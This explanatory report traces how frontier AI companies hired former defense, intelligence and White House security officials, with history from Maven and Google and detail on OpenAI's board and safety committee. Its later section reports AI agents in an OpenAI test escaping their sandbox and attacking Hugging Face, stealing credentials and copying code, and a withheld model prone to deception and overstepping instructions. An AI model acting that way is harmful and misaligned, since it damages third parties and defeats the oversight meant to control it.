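# Former National Security, Intelligence and Military Officials at Frontier AI Companies

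## Who these officials are and what the companies hired them for

OpenAI announced on November 2, 2026 that Dan Driscoll would become its senior counselor for national security modernization, a newly created post. He had left his job as US Army secretary two months earlier, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Driscoll is one of many such hires. Since 2024 the frontier AI companies, meaning the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI), have recruited retired generals, White House security staff, and veterans of the CIA and FBI. Over that period the companies also took on defense work and began to talk about AI as a rivalry between countries. The questions are how much power the recruits' jobs carry, whether the recruits caused the turn toward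 defense or were hired because of it, and whether they helped or crowded out work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires significant officials to get closer to the government and do more business with its agencies. Lee is an outsider inferring this from a pattern, and his explanation fits some hires better than others. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in August 2025 to run corporate security worldwide. Lee's explanation fits Mahairas poorly, because keeping out foreign spies does not directly bring in sales. It therefore helps to know the officials' backgrounds before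 guessing what the companies wanted from them.

### The agencies

The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* defines the NSC as the body that advises the president on foreign policy, national security and homeland security. People usually use "the NSC" to mean its White House staff, who gather the departments' views and present options to the president. Most of them are policy experts on loan from the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (2025), so a former NSC official has usually worked at another agency too. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the staff had shrunk to fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025, a level last seen under Eisenhower, and argues that the council has in effect stopped coordinating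 policy.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications, which is known as signals intelligence, and protects the government's own. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes analysts and linguists who deploy to hostile areas with troops, and staff who produce the codes that secure American weapons. Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, defends the Pentagon's networks and the country's critical infrastructure, and one officer runs both it and the NSA at the same time (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A former NSA director such as Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, therefore knows how states break into networks and how they try to keep others out.

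The CIA collects intelligence abroad, mainly through human sources, analyzes it for the president and carries out covert operations. Unlike the CIA, the FBI has police powers. It investigates crimes and leads counterintelligence inside the United States, the work of finding foreign spies. People with that experience can help an AI company in California protect its secrets from theft.

Two Pentagon offices come up repeatedly. One is the policy office, formally the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which writes the National Defense Strategy. It also issues yearly planning guidance that steers the armed services' budgets, reviews war plans, represents the Pentagon at the NSC and negotiates defense agreements with other governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Its alumni know what the Pentagon is trying to do and how it deals with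 allies, but they may have no experience buying software.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is much closer to the AI companies' business, since it works to get data tools and AI used across the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces it to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. A December 2021 memo created the present office as the center's successor and made it report directly to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

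Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the 2018 center, said that move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority." Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, disagreed, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement let it move faster. Both men helped run the office, so neither is a neutral judge of it. For an AI company, the move means that a former official who left at the start of 2025 learned a chain of command that no longer exists.

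### Clearances, classified networks and contracts

A security clearance is the government's permission for a named person to see classified information. Holders can see only the information their work requires. People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. An agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor them, and investigators examine their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Access ends when the job does, but for about two years a new sponsor can usually restore the clearance without a new investigation. Someone who left government recently can therefore usually regain access faster than a software engineer who has never held a clearance and may wait many months for one.

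Governments do secret work on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet. A company cannot serve these networks from its usual data centers, so a copy of the model has to run on machines inside the network, and people with security clearances have to maintain it. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*).

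This matters for usage policies, a company's rules on what customers may do with its models. A company can monitor ordinary customers for abuse and close their accounts. It may see far less of what happens on a classified network, so more depends on the contract's terms and on what the model will refuse to do. The Pentagon holds that suppliers should allow "all lawful uses" and add no limits of their own. A former official who negotiates such a contract is therefore also negotiating how much of the company's usage policy will still apply.

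Newspapers usually report the ceiling of these contracts, which is the most the government may spend. If an agency signs a contract with a $100 million ceiling and orders $3 million of work, the company has $3 million of business, and the agency can order more without holding a new competition. The amount ordered is therefore the figure to use when judging whether a hire "brought in" a contract.

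### What a former official can offer

Knowledge of how the government buys is probably among the most useful things these officials bring to a young company. One office writes the requirement, another holds the money, and only a contracting officer can commit the government to pay, so even a general who wants the product cannot buy it. Companies that do not know this can spend a year pitching to people who lack the authority to approve a purchase.

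How useful an official's personal contacts are depends on who is in office. Driscoll went to law school with Vice President JD Vance, but he left the Pentagon after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, as Constantin recounts from *The Wall Street Journal*. It is hard to say how much his Pentagon contacts can help while Hegseth runs the department. The cuts at the NSC make it similarly hard to judge how useful contacts there are for people who served under President Biden.

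A security clearance lets its holder work on classified deployments or attend briefings about threats that officials cannot discuss with uncleared people, but it is of little use to someone whose job is to give speeches.

The companies also hired these officials for their tradecraft, the working methods of spies and of those who catch them. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a tempting target because anyone who copies them has the model. A thief might get them through the network or through an employee, and few people outside government have experience watching staff for that kind of threat. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff.

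Reputation differs from the other assets these officials bring because it can have an effect even if the official does nothing. A famous general's name can reassure a Pentagon buyer, or a senator who wonders whether the company can keep a secret. It can also alarm users who fear surveillance. Reputation is the asset journalists notice first, and it is nearly impossible for outsiders to measure.

### Four kinds of role

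The companies have put former officials into four kinds of job, which draw on these assets in different proportions and carry very different powers.

| Role | What the holder can decide | Assets it mainly uses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing board | Votes on the company's direction and on who runs it | Reputation, contacts, understanding of threats | Paul Nakasone at OpenAI |
| Advisory post | Nothing formally; offers advice and introductions | Reputation, contacts | Dan Driscoll at OpenAI; David Cohen, twice a CIA deputy director, on Anthropic's national security advisory council |
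| Policy and sales | Drafts the company's positions, runs a team, negotiates with agencies | Knowledge of buying, contacts, clearance | Mostly former NSC and Pentagon officials |
| Company security | Who enters which building or system; how the company vets and monitors staff | Tradecraft, clearance | Aristedes Mahairas at OpenAI |

Officials with formal power at these companies may have little daily influence, and vice versa. A director can help block a contract or remove a chief executive, but boards meet a few times a year and mostly see what management brings them. A head of national security policy has no board vote but may write the first draft of every position the company takes toward the Pentagon. A security chief can lock a researcher out of a room but might never be asked about military work. A count of former officials that combines these jobs therefore reveals little about who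 sets the company's direction.

### Who does not count

The term "former security official" covers anyone who held a defense, intelligence, military, diplomatic or White House security post before joining a company. It excludes two groups that are often included.

Career salespeople run many companies' government business, and job titles don't reliably distinguish them from former security officials. According to the *Leadership* page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, its present head, Cameron Stanley, was chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary from 2022 to 2024, then "National Security Transformation Lead" at Amazon Web Services before returning to the Pentagon. He was a former security official while at Amazon, but a colleague with the same title who had spent twenty years selling cloud storage would not have been. His return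 also shows that people move from technology companies into the Pentagon as well as out of it. The distinction matters for the argument about cause because a company that hires a veteran seller to federal agencies has plainly already decided to sell to them. Such a hire is hardly evidence that someone from the security world persuaded the company to do so.

The other group worked in government on something else. A White House job, for example, may have involved health care, judges or the press office. Elected politicians are harder to classify. Roy Blunt, a former senator, sits on the same Anthropic council as Cohen. The council is clearly within the subject of this report, but Blunt doesn't meet the definition because he never held a security post in the executive branch.

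### What the law restricts

US law generally lets former officials work for a company that sells to their old agency, but limits how they may deal with that agency on the company's behalf. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which studied the rules for the Pentagon, former officials may not represent others before their old agency on matters they worked on, and senior officials may not represent anyone before it for one to two years. A 2017 law, known as Section 1045, also bans people who held senior ranks at the Pentagon from lobbying the department. Former officials may generally still advise the company on strategy or products and work with allied governments, the main focus of Driscoll's job.

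The extra ban lasts two years for officers of three-star rank and above and civilians of equivalent grade, and one year for lower-ranking generals and admirals, according to Mondaq's *What All Defense Contractors Should Know About New DOD-Specific Lobbying Restrictions*. *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities*, a lawyers' note for contractors, warns that the ban covers not only meetings but also behind-the-scenes work in support of a lobbying contact.

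In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen Section 1045 by confining the two-year ban to the service or office where the person had worked and dropping the restriction on background work, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*. The department argued that the present limits cut it off from its former staff's expertise and make recruiting harder. IDA was somewhat sympathetic to that argument, and called Section 1045 the most problematic of the provisions it examined. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the changes would make it easier for companies to win contracts through connections instead of good work. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft and argues for a more restrained foreign policy, said that former officials already get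 around cooling-off periods by calling their work consulting.

Freeman's complaint points to a real gap. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked Congress to extend the ban to strategic consulting and business development, which are ordinary work for advisers and policy chiefs at AI companies. A similar Pentagon request failed in 2020. Under the 2026 version, a retired Army general could lobby the Navy or the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office without waiting the two years.

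## Silicon Valley's personnel ties to defense and intelligence before the frontier labs

People have moved between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley for about as long as the Valley has existed, but the early ones were mostly engineers who built military equipment. Frederick Terman, a Stanford engineering professor, ran a Harvard laboratory during the Second World War that developed ways to jam enemy radar. Afterward he brought military research money to Stanford and conceived an industrial park on its land, where companies could work beside the university's laboratories. Two of his former students, William Hewlett and David Packard, were putting up buildings for their electronics company there in 1957, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded nearby that year, made silicon chips under defense contracts.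 Packard later served as deputy secretary of defense from 1969 to 1971, then returned to Hewlett-Packard.

### William Perry and the "Last Supper"

William Perry moved between private industry and the Pentagon more than once. A mathematician, he directed Sylvania's defense electronics laboratories, then in 1964 co-founded ESL, which worked on electronic reconnaissance, the collection of signals from foreign radars and transmitters. He ran ESL until 1977, when the Carter administration put him in charge of the Pentagon's research and weapons buying. There he pushed for stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, according to the encyclopedia entry *William James Perry*. After 1981 he worked at a San Francisco investment bank that specialized in technology companies, and in March 1993 he returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary of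 defense.

The government wanted Perry because he knew how to build things it needed. The AI companies, by contrast, have the technology and have recently hired people mostly for their knowledge of the government.

Perry is also central to technology executives' account of how the Valley and the Pentagon fell out. In the fall of 1993, he and the defense secretary, Les Aspin, invited about two dozen heads of defense contractors to a dinner at the Pentagon now known as the "Last Supper." Perry told them to plan for "a new low plateau" in military spending. He reportedly said that the department expected companies to go out of business and would stand by and watch. The defense budget fell by more than 15% between 1991 and 1996, according to WBUR's *The Last Supper* (2023). Over the next two decades, mergers reduced dozens of large contractors to five.

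Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, dates the split between commercial technology and defense from that dinner, a story that suits Palantir because it sells itself as the remedy. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025), a Vanderbilt University paper, challenges the usual account, which there are good reasons to doubt. Perry's guests ran weapons contractors, and mergers among those companies do not explain why the founders of a search engine would ignore the Pentagon. Two other explanations in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* seem stronger. Internet companies were making plenty of money from consumers, and after 2001 the Pentagon spent heavily on what it needed for Iraq and Afghanistan. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance then added hostility to what had mostly been indifference.

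### In-Q-Tel, Google and Regina Dugan

In 1999, before Silicon Valley had returned to defense work, the CIA set up In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests government money in startups whose products the intelligence agencies might use. Norman Augustine, one of the contractors at Perry's dinner, helped found it, and Gilman Louie, a video game executive, became its first chief. In-Q-Tel usually takes a small stake and pays the startup to adapt its product for an agency, so the startup gains a government customer as well as funding.

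Palantir received about $2 million from In-Q-Tel in an early round and was doing business with the security agencies by 2008. In-Q-Tel also invested in the mapping company Keyhole, which Google bought in 2004 and whose software became the basis for Google Earth. *Google Adds (Even More) Links to the Pentagon* (Shachtman, 2012) describes a 2009 visit to Air Force targeting staff who used a Google Earth map of Afghanistan's hospitals, mosques and schools to help decide which buildings to bomb. Google had become useful to air strike planners without hiring an official or writing software for them.

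The company also turned to the NSA for help after hackers broke into its systems in 2009. It sold millions of dollars' worth of search equipment to the NSA and to the agency that analyzes satellite images, but a former executive told Shachtman that it scorned any request to customize its software. Government work brought in a tiny part of its revenue.

In March 2012 Google hired Regina Dugan, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. People rarely moved between Google and Washington at that level then. At Google she ran a group called Advanced Technology and Projects, which borrowed DARPA's method of hiring engineers for short fixed terms and giving them about two years to show that an idea worked. She gave Google a way to organize research, which it used for consumer products. The group's best-known projects were a phone with replaceable modules and a phone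 that could map a room in three dimensions. Dugan left for Facebook in 2016.

### Eric Schmidt and Keith Alexander

The Pentagon made the next big push in 2015, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced an office in Mountain View, less than four miles from Google's headquarters, to buy from technology companies in months instead of years. Its staff relied on "other transactions," agreements exempt from most federal procurement rules. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist there, noticed that a new law let the Pentagon move a successful prototype under such an agreement into production without another competition. About three years after it opened, the office had awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the Pentagon as a whole made $18 billion worth of these agreements in 2024. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon procurement under President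 Obama and encouraged the use of these agreements in some cases, warned that they were also well suited to sweetheart deals.

Carter wanted advice from the Valley as well as products. In 2016 he created the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt. Schmidt had run Google for a decade and remained executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until January 2018, so for almost two years he advised the Pentagon on technology while chairing a company that could sell technology to it. The board had no power to sign contracts, but Defense One's *Defense Innovation Board Director Moves to Google* (2020) credits its advice with shaping JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and the center that Jack Shanahan later ran. Schmidt also promoted other transaction agreements to Congress, and the board helped write the Pentagon's ethical principles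 for AI.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt also chaired it. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, and the other members included Louie and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and urged much more spending. Critics objected that Schmidt was investing in AI startups through his own venture firm while he chaired the commission.

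Schmidt had a conflict of interest, but that doesn't mean officials got the idea from him. Robert Work had been arguing inside the Pentagon for years that AI could offset Chinese and Russian military strength. Schmidt gave officials who already believed this a prominent ally from industry. A government commission had presented AI as a contest with China well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

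Amazon's appointment of Keith Alexander to its board in September 2020 more closely resembles the later appointments at AI companies. Alexander had led the NSA from 2005 to 2014, and the year after he joined the board, the NSA chose Amazon for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon was already a strong candidate, having run a cloud for the CIA since 2013 under a contract worth up to $600 million. Microsoft protested the NSA award, government auditors upheld part of the protest, and the NSA reviewed the bids and picked Amazon again. There is no public evidence that Alexander took part in the contract competition, though the timing looks suspicious. The contract record alone isn't enough to determine what Amazon gained from having him on its board.

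### What Google was to build for Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google joined that September to build software that would detect objects in the footage, classify them by type and, to a limited extent, track them between frames. Air Force analysts would then use the labels to look for targets.

The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) gives the fullest account of how the deal came about. Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, told colleagues that they had won a five-month race among large technology companies. Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, and she expected spending on the program to reach $250 million a year. She also linked the contract to the Pentagon's larger move to cloud computing, and called the department's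 faster security certification of Google's cloud "priceless."

In October 2017 Shanahan, then the general leading Maven, visited about 50 members of the Google team. A week later some of them went to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the drone analysts who would test the software from June 2018. The engineers kept revising the product for the analysts, including its user interface, although Google had earlier refused to customize a search engine. Quartz's *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google Earth-like AI surveillance tool*, which draws on emails that Gizmodo obtained, describes a more ambitious system that Google managers had reportedly pitched. It would let a user click on any building in a city to see everything connected with it, and follow vehicles and crowds in near-real time.

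Google held the contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia company, on terms that barred the Pentagon from naming Google without its approval. Google's executives knew the contract would become public anyway. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud unit's chief scientist, warned that military AI would be "red meat to the media" and worried about damage to the company's image.

### The protest and the withdrawal

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). It said that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud unit, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but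 leaked emails later contradicted her.

The disagreement was partly about how closely software must be connected to a strike for its makers to share responsibility. Google accurately described Maven as low-resolution object identification intended to save lives. The protesters saw that identifying objects is an early step in choosing what to attack, and that Google would have little say over how the Air Force used the results once it had the software.

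On June 1 Google told employees that it would let the Maven contract expire in March 2019. Within a week it published AI principles in which it pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google also promised to continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care and search and rescue. The pledge was narrower than the ban on warfare technology that employees had asked for. It may not have prohibited Maven itself, since the principal purpose of labeling video is arguably not to cause injury.

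Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI that October, saying the contract might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Because it lacked those certifications, Google may have been unlikely to win the contract even without the protest. The hoped-for $250 million a year from Maven would have been only about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue.

Google's withdrawal didn't stop Project Maven. In March 2019 a senior vice president, Kent Walker, told staff that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, according to an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained. Palantir, Amazon, Anduril and later Anthropic contributed to Maven, which is now a permanent military program. Chris Lynch, who recruited technologists for the Pentagon, had predicted in the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon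 tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* that the department would go ahead with less capable engineers if it had to, which he thought would make dangerous mistakes more likely. Former officials at AI companies now make much the same argument for working with the military.

### How Google rebuilt its defense business

By November 2019, Walker was saying publicly that Google was eager for more defense contracts that fit its principles. Six months later, the company hired Josh Marcuse, the executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, as head of strategy and innovation for its public sector business. Marcuse had managed the staff of the board, which Schmidt chaired, and described part of that job as building a bridge between Washington and Silicon Valley.

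In 2022 Google created a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, to sell to governments. That December the Pentagon made Google one of four companies eligible for orders under a $9 billion cloud contract, the successor to JEDI. Google had also won a place on a large CIA cloud contract. Only in May 2023 did the subsidiary announce its board, according to Washington Technology's *Meet Google Public Sector’s new board of directors* (2023). Five of the six outside directors had held senior military or intelligence posts:

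| Director | Earlier post |
|---|---|
| Dave Goldfein (chair) | Air Force chief of staff |
| Dawn Meyerriecks | Head of the CIA's science and technology directorate |
| Raymond Thomas | Commander of US Special Operations Command |
| Nadja West | Army lieutenant general |
| Heather Wilson | Secretary of the Air Force |

The subsidiary also hired Stephen Hager, a retired Army major general who had served at Cyber Command, as its first chief information security officer.

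Goldfein said that the directors would have significant input on how Google applied its AI principles to this market, along with the usual powers over finances, leadership and acquisitions. So Google gave retired commanders a say in applying rules it had written after employees objected to military work. How much they used it is not public. Alphabet kept control of the subsidiary, and five Google executives sat on the same board.

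It is fairly clear from the dates that Google decided to return to defense work before it hired Marcuse, and that it won its place on the big cloud contracts before it announced its board of former commanders. The hires may have helped it win more contracts, but they can't explain the decision to return. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

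Close to 600 employees, and later about a thousand, signed a letter against that 2026 agreement, but management did not back down. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had shut down many of the mailing lists they once used to organize. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. By 2026 it had an entire subsidiary that depended on government customers, whereas Maven, which it gave up in 2018, had been an experiment.

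### How large the contracts were

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, estimated in April 2024 that large technology companies' military and intelligence contracts from 2019 to 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. He made the estimate for Brown University's Costs of War project by adding up the maximum values of the largest publicly known contracts.

The total is a ceiling, so it can be far more than the companies earned. In 2021, for example, the Army gave Microsoft a contract for combat goggles with a ceiling of almost $22 billion. Soldiers reported headaches and nausea, the Army bought far fewer goggles than the ceiling allowed, and Microsoft handed the program to Anduril in 2025. When several companies compete for orders under one cloud contract ceiling, that ceiling can also be far more than any one of them earns.

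The estimate is also incomplete. González's *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* notes that many of the largest contracts are classified and missing from procurement databases, and that technology companies receive large subcontracts through little-known intermediaries. Google's work on Maven through ECS Federal was one such arrangement. González also cites a separate estimate of at least $28 billion awarded to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet between 2018 and 2022. The two figures cover different companies, years and contracts, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Both consist largely of spending on computing services and equipment, and neither shows how much the government was spending on AI.

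### What the frontier companies inherited

The frontier companies could draw on people who had already worked in both Silicon Valley and defense or intelligence. González counted at least fifty former defense officials in venture capital and private equity, many of them helping technology startups find government business. For a general or Pentagon official in 2024, technology was a fairly ordinary second career, which it had not been when Dugan joined Google. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, directly connected the company to In-Q-Tel, where he was also a trustee.

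The frontier labs also benefited from existing cloud contracts. Microsoft and Amazon had spent years getting data centers approved for secret work, so OpenAI could reach classified customers through Microsoft, and Anthropic through Amazon, without building such facilities themselves. The Pentagon already had an office for buying AI and a way to sign agreements quickly. A young company still needed someone who understood these arrangements, but it did not have to persuade the government that commercial software was worth buying.

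Maven, however, was a contract for a particular job, and Google's employees could read a description of it and decide whether they objected. A language model can do many jobs, from summarizing maintenance manuals to sorting intercepted messages, so a company that supplies one to the military cannot judge all its uses when it signs the contract.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also made promises that earlier suppliers had not. Google's employees could appeal to an informal motto, "Don't be evil," but OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company around safety research. Many employees joined the two labs for those reasons, and they had reason to ask whether a new colleague from the Pentagon would help with that work or divert the company from it.

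## Intelligence and security figures on governing boards

A company's directors choose and can dismiss its chief executive, and they vote on the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change in the company's legal form. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the organization's mission.

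Each director has only one vote and cannot give the staff orders alone. But under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, directors can inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, including records of safety tests and security incidents that most employees never hear about. Executives handle nearly everything else. They negotiate contracts, write the usage policy, choose research projects and, at most companies, decide when a product is ready. A retired general on the board who opposed a deal with the Pentagon might therefore never get to vote on it.

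### Will Hurd at OpenAI

Will Hurd worked undercover for the CIA for about nine years, then served three terms in Congress as a Republican from Texas. He joined OpenAI's board in May 2021, four months after leaving the House, and resigned in mid-2023 to run for president.

OpenAI did not turn toward defense work during the two years that Hurd, a CIA veteran, sat on its board, and its usage policy still prohibited military uses when he left. Having a CIA veteran on the board is therefore not enough to move a company in that direction.

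In April 2023, during Hurd's term, executives told the board that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology, *The New York Times* reported the following year. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not call the FBI. Hurd was well qualified to judge the incident, but it is not publicly known whether he thought they should have called the FBI.

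Hurd and two other directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, before four of the remaining six removed Sam Altman as chief executive that November. Four votes would not have been enough on the old board of nine. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but employees and investors refused to accept the decision. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's later restructuring to that episode.

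### Paul Nakasone's appointment

Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024, about four months after he stepped down as head of the NSA and Cyber Command. According to OpenAI (2024), he had helped create Cyber Command, led it longer than anyone else, and served with cyber units in Iraq, Afghanistan and South Korea. He was also the founding director of a national defense institute at Vanderbilt University, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

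OpenAI gave only security reasons for appointing Nakasone. It wanted to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (Associated Press, 2024). It also hoped he would help it understand how AI could detect attacks on institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks. OpenAI did not mention selling to the Pentagon in the announcement.

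Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's cybersecurity work under Nakasone, was already advising OpenAI on security by May 2024, so the company could get that kind of expertise without giving anyone a board vote. Making Nakasone a director gave him authority over management and brought OpenAI a much better-known figure.

### How the Safety and Security Committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, less than two weeks after news that the company had disbanded its team for controlling far more capable AI. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led the committee. Its other members were directors Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and five of the company's technical and policy leaders (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards, so Altman was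 helping to review safety practices at the company he ran. Nakasone joined the committee when he joined the board.

Altman left the committee in September, Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on. Under the new arrangement, described in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee, "along with the full board," could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It would also approve the company's framework for judging whether a model was safe to launch.

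Nakasone had by then supported at least one increase in oversight of management. The directors gave the committee its authority through a unanimous written consent dated September 15, 2024, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites. Delaware law requires every director to agree to such a consent, so Nakasone and Altman must both have agreed to it. OpenAI has not published the text.

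In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change only after securing several promises about the committee:

- It remains part of the nonprofit and can halt a release even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
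- The corporation must sign a contract giving it an effective right of approval over safety and security matters in developing and releasing models.
- Directors deciding those matters may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits.
- Kolter stays off the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

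The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) called the committee a "critical decision maker." Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected it to play a "pretty active role," according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory," since he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

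Weissman had a point about who sat on the boards. Apart from Kolter, the two boards had the same directors, so Nakasone was helping to direct the corporation that he supervised for the nonprofit.

### What the committee has done with them

Soon after the restructuring, Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee looked at "the entire swath of safety and security issues," not only threats to human existence. He would not say whether it had ever held back a model, because its proceedings were confidential.

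Kolter had to say more under oath at the Musk trial in May 2026. He testified that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and had in effect delayed others by asking for more data before its final review. He said management had not pushed back. His testimony partly answers Weissman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found it encouraging but noted that it is still unknown when and why the committee sought the delays. Nakasone's part in them is also unknown.

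An incident two months after the trial was much closer to Nakasone's own field. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. On June 27, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required."

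This was a network intrusion by a company that a former head of Cyber Command had helped oversee for two years. It counts against the idea that his presence would be enough to keep OpenAI's systems under control. It is weaker evidence about his judgment, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff. A committee without staff depends heavily on what management chooses to report. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

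In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He knows a great deal about how training can produce models with dangerous aims, which a career in signals intelligence does not teach. If he stays off the corporation's board, he will be the second director, after Kolter, without a seat on both boards.

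Later that month OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained publicly that it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a decision by OpenAI and does not mention the committee. Managers may have stopped the release before the directors needed to, so the committee may not deserve credit for the decision.

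### The objections to Nakasone

Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance files in 2013, wrote "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" the day after OpenAI appointed Nakasone to its board (Roytburg, 2024). He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, and called the choice a betrayal of everyone's rights. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell few other people, and Nakasone had run an agency that collects communications. In December 2023, he confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that the NSA bought commercial records of Americans' internet traffic, which it could do without a warrant.

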